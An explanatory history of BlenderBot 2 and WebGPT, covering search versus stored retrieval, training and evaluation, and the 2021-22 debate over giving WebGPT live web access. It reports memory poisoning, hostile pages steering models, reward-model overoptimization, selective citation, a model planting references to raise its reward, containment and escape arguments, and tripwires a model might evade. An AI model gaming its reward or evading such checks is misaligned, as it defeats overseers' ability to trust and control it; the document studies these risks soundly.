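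They trained it on another crowdsourced dataset, Multi-Session Chat, in which pairs of workers held up to five short conversations as the same two characters. Workers pretended that hours or days had passed between conversations, and a different person could take over a character after reading a summary. The dataset has outlasted the chatbot, and *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) still used it to test long-term memory.

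In conversations with crowdworkers, one version with memory referred to the worker's topics from earlier sessions in 33.8% of its replies, compared with 14.5% for the original BlenderBot. Facebook AI advertised a 17% improvement in engagingness and a 55% improvement in the use of earlier sessions. But those percentages match the results for a model trained without Wizard of the Internet, as listed on the *BlenderBot 2.0* project page of ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research. The model of the same size trained for both search and memory improved by about 3% and 41% on the same measures.

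BlenderBot 2's memory raised the question of whether users could teach it to make offensive statements, as they had with Microsoft's Tay. In Engadget's *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish*, Kurt Shuster of Facebook said that it "does not learn directly from user input, as Tay did". Its weights stayed fixed, and it kept each person's notes separate, so what one user said could not change its replies to another. What a user said could still change later replies to that same user, so the memory was a limited form of learning from users.

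### Stored pages compared with Bing

Komeili and colleagues also ran what appears to be the first direct comparison between a chatbot using a stored collection and one using a search engine. They tested two stored collections, a copy of Wikipedia and the web crawl. The web crawl was larger, with 250 million passages, roughly twelve times as many as DPR's copy of Wikipedia.

Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the words that a person really wrote:

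perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

Here N is the number of tokens in the human replies, and p(token) is the probability the model gave to each one. Lower perplexity is better. If a reply has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

They also measured word overlap in two ways. One score compares the model's reply with the wizard's reply, and the other compares it with the sentences that the wizard clicked on. These are their validation results for models of similar size trained on Wizard of the Internet:

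| What the model received | Perplexity | Overlap with human reply | Overlap with clicked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.4 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Stored Wikipedia, best method | 17.1 | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| Stored web crawl, best method | 17.4 | 17.9 | 6.8 |
| Stored web crawl, searched with a written query | 17.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 |
| Pages chosen by Bing | 16.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Pages that the wizard's own search found | 13.8 | 18.1 | 7.5 |
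| Only the sentences that the wizard clicked | 10.6 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

Retrieving documents from the stored web crawl did not improve perplexity over using no documents. With Bing, perplexity fell from 17.4 to 16.3, or to 16.4 when the team used its own copy of Wikipedia for Wikipedia addresses. The fall to 16.3 means the model gave each correct token a probability about 7% higher on average. On the test set, perplexity was 18.7 with no documents, 18.8 with the best method on the stored crawl and 17.7 with Bing.

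In these runs, Bing supplied only addresses, and the page text came from the same November 2020 crawl that the stored methods searched. Bing's advantage therefore came from picking better pages, not from having fresher ones. This is clearest in the two rows where a model wrote a query, since a similar kind of query gave 17.8 with the stored index and 16.3 with Bing.

Even as a test of page selection, the comparison was uneven. With Bing, the model received the first 256 tokens of each page, or roughly 200 words, whereas the stored methods supplied passages of 100 words. The wizards had also written their replies after reading search results, so a model given search results had an advantage in predicting those replies. The stored index relied on a retriever originally trained to match questions with answers, rather than to find interesting material for a conversation. A better retriever might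 have closed some of the gap.

Using the pages that the wizards found lowered perplexity much further, to 13.8. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in finding the right page. Only about 25% of the query-writing model's searches returned a page that the wizard had used, though this somewhat understates the model's usefulness, since another page may contain the same fact. Every score improved again when the team supplied only the sentences that the wizards had clicked, which suggests that finding the useful part of a page was also difficult.

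Word overlap differed little between the realistic methods. It is a weak measure for chat, because a good reply can share few words with the one the wizard wrote. Adding a second training task made the chatbot copy more from the retrieved pages, but also made it worse at conversation. At one setting, overlap with the clicked sentences rose from 6.9 to 9.5, while overlap with the human replies fell from 17.9 to 11.4. The team did not use this method in its other experiments.

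### What people made of the live version

For the human evaluation, Komeili and colleagues gave the model live Bing results. Crowdworkers chatted with either this model or one without retrieval, and after each reply they ticked boxes for the qualities the reply showed.

| Share of replies judged | No retrieval (764 replies) | Live Bing search (757 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
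| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

The increase in knowledgeable replies is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in incorrect replies is less certain. One model gave about 54 incorrect replies and the other about 40. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. That calculation treats every reply as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since the replies came from only about 100 conversations per model. The people judging accuracy were also the people chatting, so they could easily have missed plausible mistakes.

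The baseline had no retrieval, so the experiment shows that live search was better than nothing, but not that it was better than a stored index, which wasn't tested. A chatbot reading old Wikipedia pages might also have seemed more knowledgeable than the baseline. The baseline may also have been unusually weak, because the team had trained it on conversations in which wizards stated facts they had just looked up, so it learned to make such statements without any means of checking them.

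Facebook AI announced that the released chatbot hallucinated 3.0% of the time, down from 9.1% for the original BlenderBot. In the results from ParlAI, the 3.0% rate was for the chatbot using internet search throughout. When the same model decided for itself whether to search the web, consult its memory or do neither, the rate was 6.0%. The difference between these two settings is better evidence that searching helped than the comparison with the original BlenderBot, because the new chatbot also had new training data.

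Komeili and colleagues published some of the model's failures. In one, it said that the singer Bruno Mars had worked on the song "Bodak Yellow", apparently because he had collaborated with its performer, Cardi B, on other songs. In another, it left the name of a music venue out of its search query, so it found nothing about the venue. It also credited a research paper to the people who wrote a related one. Sometimes it had the right information but still gave a generic reply.

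### Choosing between stored pages and live search

Freshness, storage limits and the quality of search-engine ranking were the team's reasons for preferring a search engine, and their automatic tests examined only the last of these. Developers face several other trade-offs when they choose:

| | Stored collection | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Ends at the date of the copy. Updating it means collecting and encoding pages again. | Can include pages from the same day, once the search engine has found them. |
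| Coverage | Limited by the developers' storage. | As wide as the search engine's index, though the model reads only the top few results. |
| Reproducibility | Another team with the same copy can repeat the test years later. | Pages and rankings change, so the same query can return different text. |
| Leaked test answers | Developers can look for test material in the copy and delete it. | A page containing the answers can appear at any time, so developers have to filter results during the test. |
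| Cost and delay | A lot of computing and storage at the start, then fast lookups. | No index to build, but each query takes time and may carry a charge. |
| Control over sources | Developers choose the pages and can inspect them. | The search company decides what ranks highly and can change it without notice. |
| Exposure to hostile pages | Hostile text may already be in the copy, but outsiders cannot add more. | Anyone who gets a page into the results can put text in front of the model. |

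Setting up a stored collection can take considerable computing resources. If each of the 250 million passages had an uncompressed vector of 768 numbers, as in DPR, the vectors alone would take up about 770 gigabytes at four bytes a number.

Researchers publish their tests, so answers can leak to a chatbot with live search. If someone put the Wizard of the Internet test conversations on an ordinary web page, the chatbot could copy a wizard's reply and score higher without conversing any better. The human evaluation avoided this problem because its conversations were new.

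In the automatic tests, the team paired Bing's ranking with crawled text, which was a compromise between the two columns. This kept out pages written after November 2020, but it also meant the system couldn't use more recent information.

### Search engines as a safety measure

In the paper's section on societal impact, Komeili and colleagues acknowledged that websites may contain toxic, biased or false information. They treated toxicity as a familiar problem that safety classifiers might handle, and fact-checking as a separate field of research. They argued that a search engine had an advantage over a stored index because a chatbot could benefit from "decades of work in search engine safety issue mitigations". They added that people can read the model's queries and check which pages it used, which makes its mistakes easier to trace.

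This has some merit, because a search company has far more experience demoting spam and abusive sites than a small research team with a raw crawl. But search companies built those protections for human readers, who can ignore a suspicious sentence on an otherwise respectable page. The protections were not designed to catch such a sentence when a language model might treat it as an instruction. They also depend on which search engine is used, and Facebook AI said that BlenderBot 2 could work with any search engine.

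Facebook's precautions dealt with offensive language. The developers trained the model to end unsafe replies with a warning marker so that other software could replace them, and Shuster told Engadget that a separate classifier could check both the user's messages and the chatbot's. ParlAI reports that, in tests with the toolkit from Dinan and colleagues' paper on chatbot safety, at least one of the toolkit's detectors flagged 23.33% of the original BlenderBot's replies to hostile messages and 5.00% of those from the larger BlenderBot 2. These are good results for the problem that Tay had made famous, but they don't measure whether a page written by a stranger could steer the chatbot, or what it might reveal about a user in its search queries.

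Facebook released the chatbot with some of these questions unanswered. Facebook AI wrote that using the internet and long-term memory "brings new safety challenges", and argued that publishing the system would help researchers work on them. Neither the announcement nor the paper mentions a test that the chatbot had to pass before it could search the live web. Komeili and colleagues concluded that machine learning would eventually need methods that interact with the world, and that internet access was "a natural step in that direction". The containment literature had started from a presumption against such access, although it was about much more capable machines.

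### Later tests and critiques

BlenderBot 2 did fairly well in an outside evaluation at Emory University. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 100 student conversations with each of four chatbots and had trained annotators label every reply. BlenderBot 2 used facts correctly in about 20% of its replies and got them wrong in fewer than 1%. The error rate was low partly because casual conversation seldom calls for facts. The annotators found other faults more often. Across the four chatbots, about 15 to 20% of replies violated common sense.

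BlenderBot 2 did worse on harder requests. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to get help from several chatbots with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. The workers were satisfied with 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies, compared with 24.8% for the original BlenderBot and 49.3% for SeeKeR, a later Meta model. The workers blamed poor search queries for 12.1% of BlenderBot 2's replies and poor use of the results for 18.6%. These diagnoses are rough, since the workers also blamed the search query for 11.9% of replies from the original BlenderBot, which could not search.

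*There is no rose without a thorn* (Lee et al., January 2022) examined the model, its training data and its users' experience. Lee and colleagues criticized the unclear guidelines given to crowdworkers and the lack of any process for verifying information from the internet. The second criticism applies to the method as a whole. A chatbot that accurately repeats a false web page gives the user a false answer, even though it has not hallucinated in the sense of inventing something.

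The memory had a similar weakness. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with brief access to a user's chatbot could plant false statements in its memory, which it would later repeat as fact. Across 12,890 automated conversations, the chatbot repeated the falsehoods about 3.3 times as often when they were in its memory as when they were not. Keeping a separate memory for each person doesn't prevent this if two people share a device or an account.

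| Share of replies containing the falsehood | Not planted | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 13.3% | 59.4% |
| Memory and internet search | 20.3% | 50.8% |

These rates come from questions about well-known conspiracy theories and similar claims, so they are weak evidence about everyday conversation. With search on, the chatbot repeated planted falsehoods somewhat less often, perhaps because the web pages competed with the false notes. But it gave more false answers when nobody had planted anything, and Atkins and colleagues thought its training data and search results were both likely sources.

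## How WebGPT browsed, was trained and performed, December 2021

BlenderBot 2 wrote a search query, received the opening text of a few pages and replied. OpenAI's WebGPT, published five months later, could read a list of results, open one, look through it, go back and search again in different words. Nakano and colleagues made it by fine-tuning GPT-3, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. They produced versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

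WebGPT wrote paragraph-length answers to open-ended questions. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Earlier research had found that automatic scores were poor measures of quality for answers this long, so the project relied on people to judge them.

### One browsing episode

Nakano and colleagues published an example of the plain-text input the model received partway through answering a question about training neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The input began with the question, followed by a passage the model had quoted from a site about birds. A list of past actions showed that the model had searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", clicked on a result, quoted the passage and gone back. The input then gave the title of the current page, the scroll position and the visible part of the search results. It ended with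 the number of actions left, 96, and a prompt for the next action.

The model had to reply with one of these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens the page behind a numbered link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where given words occur |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the current page, with the page's title and domain name |
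| Scroll | Moves up or down by one to three steps |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to reject the question as nonsensical or controversial |

A program carried out the command, wrote a new summary and gave it to the model. If the model wrote anything other than a command, the program ignored it but still counted it as an action.

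Each step began with a fresh context that contained only the latest summary. In the crow example, the model no longer had the bird page, only the extract it had quoted. Quoting was therefore its main way of keeping a fact. If it left a page without quoting a useful fact, it had to find the page again to use that fact.

In the evaluations, the model could take up to 100 actions per question. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, ran out of actions or reached a limit on the total length of its quotes. If it had collected at least one quote, it then received the question and the numbered quotes and used them to write its answer.

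One published answer, to a question the team picked at random, explains why people consider certain words "bad". The model had saved five extracts from three websites, but its answer cites only two of the extracts, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and mostly rewords them. A reader who saw only the reference list might think the answer drew on more sources than it did.

### How pages reached the model

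The program between the model and the web performed most of a browser's functions. It sent searches to Microsoft's Bing API and turned the results into a simple page. When the model clicked a link, a script fetched the page and simplified it with Mozilla's Readability.js. The program then numbered the links, replaced images with their text descriptions and converted PDFs to text. If a page failed to load or was in a format the program couldn't handle, the model got an error message.

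The model had no command for filling in a form or typing a web address, so its access was read-only. Nakano and colleagues discussed the remaining risks of live web access in a short passage that other researchers later disputed.

Two filters made it harder for the model to copy existing answers from the web. The program removed every search result and link that led to Reddit or Quora. Because copies of a Reddit thread can also appear on other sites, the program checked each page for a run of ten words that also appeared in the question, or in the reference answer if the dataset supplied one. It replaced any matching page with an error message, but a reworded copy would still get through.

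### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could not use the browser at first because it had not been trained on the format of the commands. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to answer questions with a graphical version of the browser, which gave them essentially the same information and actions as the model had. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, each a record of the commands, quotes and final answer.

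Contractors also compared pairs of answers, mostly written by models, to the same question and chose the better one. OpenAI collected 21,548 of these comparisons. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so the two datasets took roughly 5,100 hours to produce. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of the 56 supplied about half of the data.

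WebGPT cited sources to help people compare its answers. Without citations, someone judging the accuracy of an explanation of inflation must either know some economics or spend a long time researching it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that citations made this more manageable, because a person could check whether a reliable source supported each claim. Citations also made the task less ambiguous. DeepMind's GopherCite used a similar approach in 2022.

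In the full procedure, contractors rated the trustworthiness of the sources an answer relied on, marked how well each claim was supported and then gave an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to do their own research. They were instructed to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it answered the question.

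Contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, even though they could see the quotes. Guessing would give about 50%. They agreed with researchers 74% of the time. Nakano and colleagues used only the overall preference in training, because teaching the model to predict some of the more detailed ratings had not significantly improved it. The training signal therefore mixed factual support with usefulness and readability.

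### The four training methods

Training began with behaviour cloning. The model received the text summary from each step of a demonstration and learned to predict the command the contractor had issued, and it learned to write answers in the same way. This taught it to use the browser, but copying people is unlikely to produce answers much better than theirs.

The comparisons went into a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The team took a cloned model, removed the final layer that predicts words and trained it to give a single number for a question and an answer with its references. Only the difference between two scores matters, because it determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

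p(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that a contractor prefers A. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the contractor's choice, so it is 0.31 if the contractor preferred A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B. In the second case, training would push the two scores closer together or reverse them. The team treated a tie as a 50% preference. They used about 16,000 comparisons to train the final reward models and the other 5,500 for evaluation.

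Reinforcement learning also started from the cloned model. The model browsed the live web and wrote an answer, which the reward model scored. The team ran 256 browsing environments in parallel. The published settings imply that the largest model took about 1.2 million steps before the team stopped training, counting both browser commands and written answers. After each browsing session, the model wrote 15 extra answers from the same quotes, which roughly halved the number of samples it needed.

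A reward model predicts people's judgment imperfectly, so a language model trained too hard to raise its reward score can produce answers that score well but that people don't like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. This let them track the true score while they optimized against an imperfect copy.

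To limit the problem in WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the model drifted away from the cloned one:

reward = score of the answer − 0.02 × Σ ln(p_new(token) / p_cloned(token))

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to a token it has written, and p_cloned is the probability that the cloned model gives to the same token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014 points. One such penalty hardly matters, but the penalties add up over an episode with many commands and a long answer.

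Rejection sampling, or best-of-n, uses the reward model without further training. WebGPT answers each question several times, browsing afresh each time, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. The team tried 4, 16 and 64 attempts. With 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each, a single answer could take 6,400 actions.

### Why the best model left out reinforcement learning

To compare the methods, the team asked people to choose between answers from the largest cloned model and answers from improved versions of it. People preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learning answers 58% of the time. The reward formula can be turned around to express these results in points, as ln(p / (1 − p)):

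| Version compared with the cloned model | Preference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 | 68% | 0.75 |
| For scale | 73% | 1 |

On this scale, rejection sampling helped more than twice as much as reinforcement learning, and far more than a modest increase in training data would have. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, so a gain of 0.75 would take almost six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, if the trend continued.

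Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. Best-of-64 uses much more computing power for each question. It also lets the model try many websites and judge afterwards which were useful, which helps when it is hard to predict what a link will lead to. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and it may have exploited more of the reward model's errors, because the comparisons used to train the reward model came mostly from cloned models and rejection sampling.

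Best-of-n also drifted less from the cloned model than reinforcement learning did. The standard measure of drift, KL divergence, is the average of the sum in the penalty formula. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 attempts. The largest reinforcement-learning model had drifted by about 12 when the team stopped training it, nearly four times as far for less than half the benefit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* cautions that equal amounts of drift are not equally useful, and that best-of-n gains more from a small amount. But best-of-n would need about 60,000 attempts to reach a drift of 10, so reinforcement learning is the more practical way to optimize further, provided that the reward model is good enough.

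Combining reinforcement learning with rejection sampling improved little on rejection sampling alone, possibly because both methods relied on the same reward model and so ran into the same errors. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's behaviour less varied, which gives rejection sampling fewer different attempts to choose from. The team therefore left reinforcement learning out of the three models in its main evaluations. The best of them, the 175-billion-weight model with 64 attempts, combined behaviour cloning with rejection sampling.

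The WebGPT model behind the headline results learned to browse by copying people. OpenAI also ran reinforcement learning on the live web as an experiment, and human feedback was essential to WebGPT, but later descriptions can obscure how the headline model learned to browse. For example, The RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, counts WebGPT among the method's early successes, and its outline of the method ends with a reinforcement-learning step.

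### How well it answered questions

On ELI5 questions, judges preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Both sets of answers had references, and the judges followed the same detailed procedure as in the training comparisons. The model and the demonstrators were about equally accurate.

Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not be expected to beat them, though they acknowledged it might do so by making fewer careless mistakes. The model also had 64 attempts at each question, while a demonstrator submitted one answer. The people it matched used the same stripped-down browser and spent about 15 minutes on a question, so matching them is a lower standard than matching an expert.

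The team also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted replies on Reddit, and people preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The team removed WebGPT's citations, because Reddit answers seldom have them, and hired new contractors who received only brief instructions. People had preferred an earlier system's answers to the same kind of Reddit replies 23% of the time, though that system used much less computing power.

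The 69% preference over Reddit answers is weaker evidence than the comparison with the demonstrators, though more striking. Judges had no references, so they had to check facts themselves, and differences in style could still reveal which answer came from Reddit. They were also told not to open the links in Reddit answers, which may have counted against those answers. Many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies, so the highest-voted one may not be very good. Nakano and colleagues also considered the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful.

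TruthfulQA, a harder test, consists of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure is needed because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be helpful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

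WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people. The comparison with GPT-3 was not exact, because people scored WebGPT's answers and an automatic metric scored GPT-3's. The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This accidentally left about 3% of the answers empty, and those counted as true but not informative.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly what browsing added. The team trained GPT-3 to give short answers to TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites, with and without WebGPT's output to read. That output raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5% overall, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that had no overlap with TriviaQA's training set. The experiment used the cloned model without rejection sampling, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. UnitedQA, a specialized system, still did slightly better overall, at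 70.5%.

### Where citations fell short

WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspected that this happened because ELI5 and TruthfulQA differ. They proposed training on deliberately misleading questions and paying close attention to how contractors judged sources.

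Selective citation is harder to fix, because the training procedure encourages it. Contractors judged an answer by the extracts the model had saved and did not see the pages it had passed over, so one-sided evidence could look as convincing as a fair selection. OpenAI reported early signs of cherry-picking and expected that, with a sufficiently capable model, citations would no longer be enough to judge accuracy. It hoped to use debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

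WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. To test this, Nakano and colleagues wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One affirming question was where the emperor Nero lived after faking his death. Across the three models, affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than the others. But the models usually rejected the false belief, and the team found no clear evidence that wording affected how often they did so. The experiment had only 60 questions, too few to settle the matter.

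WebGPT sometimes made assumptions that were not in the question. The team collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture.

These faults are more serious when readers trust the answer. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its citations gave its answers an "air of authority", in OpenAI's words, that could hide basic errors. People already tend to rely too much on automated advice. The contractors had detailed instructions and about ten minutes for each comparison, while an ordinary user may never open the sources.

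Citation errors remained common after companies built web search into their products. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public search assistants in August 2025 and found citation accuracy of only 40 to 68% in three of them, with frequent misattribution.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin in "deep research" systems, which divide the work of searching and writing a long report among several models. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the top-ranked open-source system of this kind in May 2026, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the model that coordinates the work and assembles the report. About 31% of that model's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. These percentages are approximate because the test covered only 20 research questions and the automatic judge matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

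Information in these systems is summarized several times, and a claim can lose its source along the way. Hirsch and colleagues told the coordinating model not to use uncited information and gave it raw extracts from the sources instead of other models' notes. With these two changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%. WebGPT had also worked from raw extracts in 2021, writing its answer directly from the passages it had quoted.

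## The dispute over WebGPT's access to the web, 2021 to 2022

WebGPT could act outside OpenAI's computers only by sending queries to Bing and following links. In a short section on the risks of live web access, Nakano and colleagues argued that this was safe for a model as weak as theirs, and that developers of stronger models should have to give stronger evidence of safety before connecting them. Over the next eight months, users of LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about advanced AI, argued about whether OpenAI should have connected the model to the web. The project's main defenders there were Jacob Hilton, who had helped lead it, and Paul Christiano, who had helped suggest it.

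### The risk assessment in the paper

Nakano and colleagues worried more about what a model might change on the web than about what it might read there. They gave the example of a model that edits Wikipedia and then cites its own edit. WebGPT's reward model scored an answer together with its references but had no information about who had written the cited page. A planted reference could therefore score as high as a genuine one, and reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to plant references.

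*WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback* described the risk of the model exploiting side effects as "very low", because the browser had no command for editing anything and the model's abilities seemed "far below what would be required" to get around that limit. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system could turn narrow access into wider access, citing Max Harms's science fiction novel *Crystal Society*. For the dangers of much more capable models, it cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

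Anyone can check the claim about the browser against the published list of commands. The claim about the model's abilities is a judgement. OpenAI's announcement based it on "our experience with GPT-3", and neither publication describes an experiment in which someone tried to make WebGPT misuse a link. The judgement was very probably right, and even the project's sharpest critic in 2022 agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky at its level of ability. But an impression from using one model is weak evidence about the next one.

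The browser also restricted the model less than the Wikipedia example suggests. Nakano and colleagues wrote only that such edits were not "directly available" to the model, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following existing links "can have side-effects". The model also wrote its own search queries, so it could send text of its choice to Microsoft.

Nakano and colleagues then proposed that as later models become more capable, the burden of proof for giving them web access should increase, "even at train time". A model that trains on the live web acts on other people's servers during training, so the safety checks that developers often plan to finish just before release would come too late. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with safety tests.

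The principle put the burden of proof on people who wanted to connect a model rather than on those who objected. Nakano and colleagues did not specify which abilities should trigger a stricter standard, what evidence would meet it or who would decide, so the principle was not yet a safety threshold.

WebGPT's developers suggested "tripwire tests" to catch exploitative behaviour early, but did not describe one. A tripwire is an opportunity to misbehave that developers set up and watch. For WebGPT, they might have made a dummy page with a link that appeared to alter a reference in the model's favour, and stopped training if the model began to seek out the link. Such a test can reveal exploitative behaviour while it is still harmless. But it only catches behaviour that the developers anticipated, and a model that recognized the test could avoid it.

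There is little evidence that OpenAI put any of this in place for WebGPT. The paper contains no tripwire design or result. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it was "working on establishing internal safeguards", which implies that they were unfinished when the model was already using the web. The paper credits two people with computer security support and a third with networking support, but it does not describe what they built or whether they were protecting the outside world from the model or OpenAI's computers from the web. OpenAI may have had safeguards that it did not publish, but outsiders could not count those as evidence.

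### Whether GPT-3 was "out of the box"

In December 2021, a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 "out of the box" (the forum's usual phrase for an AI no longer being contained) and what people should learn from it.

One commenter dismissed the worry, writing that OpenAI's business was to make AI more capable and that it had not released an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do most things a person can) only because it did not have one. The questioner replied that GPT-3 was still an AI and was sending information to outside servers.

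Another commenter answered yes, pointing to OpenAI's remark about side effects, and took "following links" to mean that OpenAI allowed only GET and HEAD requests. A HEAD request fetches a page's headers without its content and, like GET, counts as read-only. The commenter warned that GET requests often have side effects anyway, and wrote that browsers had cut back on loading links in advance because too many users were accidentally logging themselves out, deleting files or banning people.

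The account of GET and HEAD is the commenter's interpretation. Nakano and colleagues described the browser in terms of queries and links and did not state which HTTP methods it allowed, but the interpretation is plausible because ordinary links send GET requests. Links that delete files or ban people usually work only for someone who is logged in, and WebGPT could not have logged in by itself because it had no way to type a password. Any side effects it could cause were probably minor, such as triggering a badly designed link that anyone on the web could have clicked.

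Whether GPT-3 was "out" depends on what the box was supposed to prevent. It was out by the standard of the containment literature, which began by cutting off the internet. If the aim was to stop the model from deliberately changing things, the browser still largely prevented that. One participant concluded, more pessimistically, that the organizations likely to build advanced AI don't practise boxing at all, so people should stop relying on it in their plans.

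### Hilton's case for early access

Hilton, who led the project jointly with Nakano, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman, explained his reasons for it in early 2022 in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, and a "warm-up" is a practical project that resembles the harder task of aligning an AGI. He thought truthfulness was a good warm-up because avoidable false statements were a failure that developers could already study, and WebGPT's references had given people a better way to judge its claims.

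He then addressed the objection that such work encourages researchers to let models act in the outside world. He thought it deserved serious attention but that "the case for it is weak". He mainly argued that more capable models need less access to do harm. A weak model might need to post on websites to do damage, while a very strong one might need only a search box. Restrictions would therefore have to be severe to provide real safety, and he found it hard to justify hindering research that much.

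This reasoning also weakens one of the two grounds on which Hilton and his co-authors had called WebGPT safe. If a stronger model can do harm through a search box, then limiting its browser to queries and links will offer less protection with each new model, and the case for connecting it to the web will depend increasingly on what the developers know about the model. That fits the principle in the paper, but Hilton did not explain what a laboratory should do if a future model failed to meet the burden of proof and the only effective restrictions were the ones he considered too expensive.

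He did favour assessing risks cautiously before each experiment and monitoring them during it. He saw the need for this as a short-term advantage, because the research "helps surface risks while the stakes are still low" and gives an organization practice in dealing with them. If the worry proved well founded, he added, researchers could pursue truthful AI in ways that involve less interaction with the world.

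The argument about low stakes depends on models improving gradually. Hilton acknowledged this when commenters asked what he meant by a "slow takeoff". He replied that catching problems early is less valuable if abilities are going to jump suddenly, because the faults of weak models may then be a poor guide to those of strong ones.

Hilton also considered a narrower version of the objection. AI might for a time be capable enough to do serious damage but not to escape from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software. Containment would work during that period, and a habit of connecting models to the web would be harmful. He did not find this argument persuasive but invited a better version of it.

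Hilton named one possible "bright line": training models on tasks that actually require "real-world side effects". He wanted people to think carefully before crossing it. The text assistant he hoped to see within a few years would do any reasonable task through text-based interfaces, as long as the task did not require such effects. It could look up flight times, for example, but not book a flight. The distinction is close to the one between read access and write access, but Hilton based his on the purpose of the task, so a model that accidentally deleted something by clicking a badly designed link would have caused a side effect without crossing the line.

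### The exchange of August 2022

In August 2022 Hilton published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. One of the misconceptions was that OpenAI did no research on aligning models too capable for people to supervise directly, and he listed WebGPT among its recent alignment work. Oliver Habryka, who led the team that runs LessWrong, objected in the comments to describing WebGPT as alignment work.

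Habryka wrote that WebGPT was approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", and that he could think of few worse directions for AI research in terms of immediate risk. He objected to rewarding a model for pursuing goals through long series of actions on the internet, where many actions have permanent effects and people can't supervise them all. He was not afraid of GPT-3 itself, but he expected such training to make models more strategic and harder to understand. He also thought the project's main result would be to draw more people into similar work, and gave the start-up Adept as a possible example.

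Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, replied with the most detailed argument on either side. He was not neutral, since Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes in the paper for suggesting the project. He believed that catastrophe was most likely to come from models that pursue goals in ways people don't understand, or that behave well in training only to deceive their developers. He thought that greater intelligence made both more likely, and that web access added very little to the danger.

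Christiano's argument implied that developers should prefer weaker models with more internet access over stronger models with less. For example, a laboratory that wants a system to answer questions about recent research could train a stronger model and keep it offline, or give a weaker one a search engine. If the two were equally useful, Christiano would choose the weaker model, because a model clever enough to do serious harm over the internet would probably find a way to do harm without it. Keeping such a model isolated would also leave the laboratory in an unstable position, since a single leak could be catastrophic.

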